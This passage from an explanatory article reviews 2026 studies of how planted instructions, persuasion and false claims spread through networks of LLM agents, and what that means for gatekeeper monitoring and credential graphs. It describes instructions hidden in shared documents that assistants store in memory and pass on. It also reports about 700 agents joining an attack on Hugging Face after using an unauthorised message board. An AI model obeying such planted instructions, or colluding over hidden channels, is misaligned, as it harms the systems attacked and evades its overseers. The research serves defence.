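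These rates suggest that Powell's assumption of certain success is too pessimistic for persuasion, though only slightly for some models. An agent that takes no harmful action hasn't necessarily resisted persuasion. When DeepSeek V4 Flash received only part of a history, it caused no harm in 60 runs, but 22 of them timed out and the other 38 ended without resolving the task.

The sample was small, with one run per scenario in each condition, so one result changes a percentage by five points. Wu and colleagues calculate that even with no harmful actions in 20 normal tasks, the true rate could be almost 14%.

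They also state that they did not demonstrate a self-spreading outbreak. They gave each history to one agent and did not test whether that agent would pass the unsafe plan to another. Separately, the researchers found that two supposedly independent test environments could exchange information over a network they shared by default. A credential graph might not include this route. However, the researchers had to supply the address, so the test doesn't show that agents would find the route themselves.

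### Harmful instructions in shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), also from September, did follow a harmful instruction through several agents. In its simulations, each person had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants never contacted each other, but people asked them to read and write documents, which the people then shared. The researchers placed the instruction in one document and tracked whether assistants stored it in memory and reproduced it in new documents.

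In 36 settings with 3 to 12 assistants, the instruction eventually affected an average of 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with two other models in between. Many of the planted goals were harmless, such as a false preference for a brand of drink. The figures fell to 27% and 91% when the researchers used only goals that threatened security.

After reading an affected document, between 69% and 100% of assistants adopted the goal, depending on the model. Spread also depended on whether unaffected assistants came across such a document, which happened in only 18% to 55% of their readings.

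Assistants that stored the instruction almost always kept it for as long as the researchers measured, up to 15 time steps. This fits the SI model's assumption that infected agents never recover. Clearing one assistant's memory would not have ended the outbreak, because the documents would still be in circulation.

No assistant needed another's credential, so a credential graph could have had no arrows between the assistants. The attack did require them to contact an outside service that the attacker controlled. The researchers say that allowing only approved outside hosts would block this version of the attack.

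The researchers also ran 12 larger simulations, each with 30 assistants and three affected documents at the start. Between 60% and 100% of the assistants were eventually affected. Those whose documents had more readers tended to be affected earlier, mainly because their users gave them earlier and more frequent tasks. To compare assistants with similar amounts of activity, the researchers looked at those with at least five turns. Of these, 93% of the well-connected assistants (181 of 194) and 92% of the poorly connected ones (94 of 102) were eventually affected, so an assistant's position made more difference to when it was affected than to whether it was.

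Position mattered much more for passing the instruction on. More than half of the affected assistants passed it to nobody, while the top 20% of spreaders caused 69% of transmissions. The three largest spreaders directly affected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each had the most readers in its simulation.

### What this implies for gatekeepers

The similar figures of 93% and 92% don't show that gatekeepers are unimportant, because a gatekeeper score doesn't measure how likely a point is to be compromised. The result is also roughly what Powell's own model would predict, because an infection given enough time reaches every point the arrows lead to, and a point's position affects only how soon the infection arrives.

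Timing still matters to defenders who watch gatekeepers to catch an intruder early. *Share-Borne AI Virus* had no valuable target and no defenders trying to stop the spread, so it could not test whether such monitoring works.

The concentration of spreading also does not show that gatekeeper scores work for agents. The researchers used a simple count of connections, the number of others that read an assistant's documents. In the smaller settings, they compared several measures of the network's shape with the share of assistants affected and found almost no relationship across the four models combined.

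In one of the larger simulations, a single document led to 22 of the 30 infections, including 14 from direct readings over 41 time steps. Watching that document might have been more useful than watching its author, just as the office's shared backup account stood out when no single server did.

An agent whose output many others read may have few permissions, and the only agent with a payroll credential may read very little. A credential graph would help an auditor find the payroll agent, but it wouldn't show which documents could lead that agent to misuse its access.

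In another simulation, position in the network had a large effect on the outcome. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents that had settled on one of two words. It then replaced some of them with agents that always insisted on the other word, and measured how many it took to change the group's choice.

| Position of the insistent agents | Median share needed to change the group's choice |
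|---|---|
| Best-connected points | 3% |
| Random points | 16% |
| Least-connected points | 35% |

These figures are for the network with the most uneven connections. The simulation used recorded behaviour from older models, including GPT-4o, and involved no credentials or harmful actions.

The two studies measured different outcomes, but a likely reason for the contrast is that the influence on Passaro and colleagues' agents could wear off. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions, so the insistent agents had to keep influencing the others, which is easier from a well-connected position. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, one document was often enough and its effect lasted. Stolen credentials are in between because they work until someone changes them or they expire.

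### Errors in small groups

An error can spread without an attacker or a harmful action. In March 2026, Xie, Zhu and colleagues gave one agent a false claim and counted how many others repeated or relied on it (*From Spark to Fire*). They tested six common frameworks for running groups of agents, two arranged as a star, two as a chain and two fully connected. In five frameworks, every agent adopted the claim in every run. In the sixth, a chain, an average of 89% did.

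These groups had only three or four agents, so a spread of 100% means two or three others accepted the claim. In a fully connected group of three, one message reaches everyone.

In the two star-shaped groups, an error that began with the central agent spread to every agent, while one that began with an outer agent had an average spread of 10% or 16%. This fits the idea that a gatekeeper can stop spread, since the central agent is a strict gatekeeper between the outer ones. But the central agent also sends messages directly to every other agent, which would make its errors spread widely anyway.

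Xie and colleagues offer their own threshold for when an error begins to grow:

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

Here β is the chance that an agent adopts the error from one neighbour in one round, δ is the chance that an affected agent corrects itself, and ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, the same eigenvalue Powell used to set the discount in Katz centrality. For a one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero, so the formula predicts no growth. Yet in a test with five agents in a chain, a harmless code word reached an average of 92% of them. The chain passed the code word along to the end without amplifying it. A threshold that works for large networks may therefore be a poor guide to a small team of agents.

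In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) separated the effect of the number of links from the effect of agents' willingness to believe an error. They connected six copies of Grok 4.3 in three ways and gave one copy a false answer.

| Links per agent | Average number of others misled directly | Share of exposed neighbours misled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% |
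| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

Extra links gave the error more chances to spread but did not make each agent more likely to accept it. When the researchers let the discussion continue on 12 of the 36 tasks, at most a third of the other agents were misled on average, even where the first agent had misled more than one.

Niu and colleagues also show mathematically that extra links needn't lower the threshold if each agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours. That condition might hold for messages but is unlikely to hold for credentials, because a password works equally well on every server it opens, whether it opens two or thirty.

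### Many agents at once

Powell's lone intruder moves to one machine at a time, but many agents in a fleet can take part in an attack at once. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, which found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Wu and colleagues note that these figures don't show how the agents found the board. The agents may have told each other about it, discovered it independently, or received similar information in their tasks.

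Agents can also fail together without influencing each other at all. Nagaraj and Lee call this a common shock, and their example is a fleet of programming agents that all receive a faulty model update or a malicious software package. They calculate the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of cases. For a very large fleet, this is

$$\frac{Mp_{\text{sys}}}{0.05} + \mu$$

M is the harm that the shock does to each agent, p_sys is the probability of the shock, and μ is the average harm from unrelated failures. If M is 1, p_sys is 3% and μ is 0.15, the result is 0.75, compared with an average of 0.18 across all cases. Adding agents doesn't reduce the result, because the shock affects them all at once.

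An auditor could not find a common shock, such as a faulty update, by following paths from one agent to another. Watching a gatekeeper would not stop it either, because the update reaches every agent directly. Nagaraj and Lee suggest giving an update to a few agents first, so that a fault does not affect the whole fleet at once.
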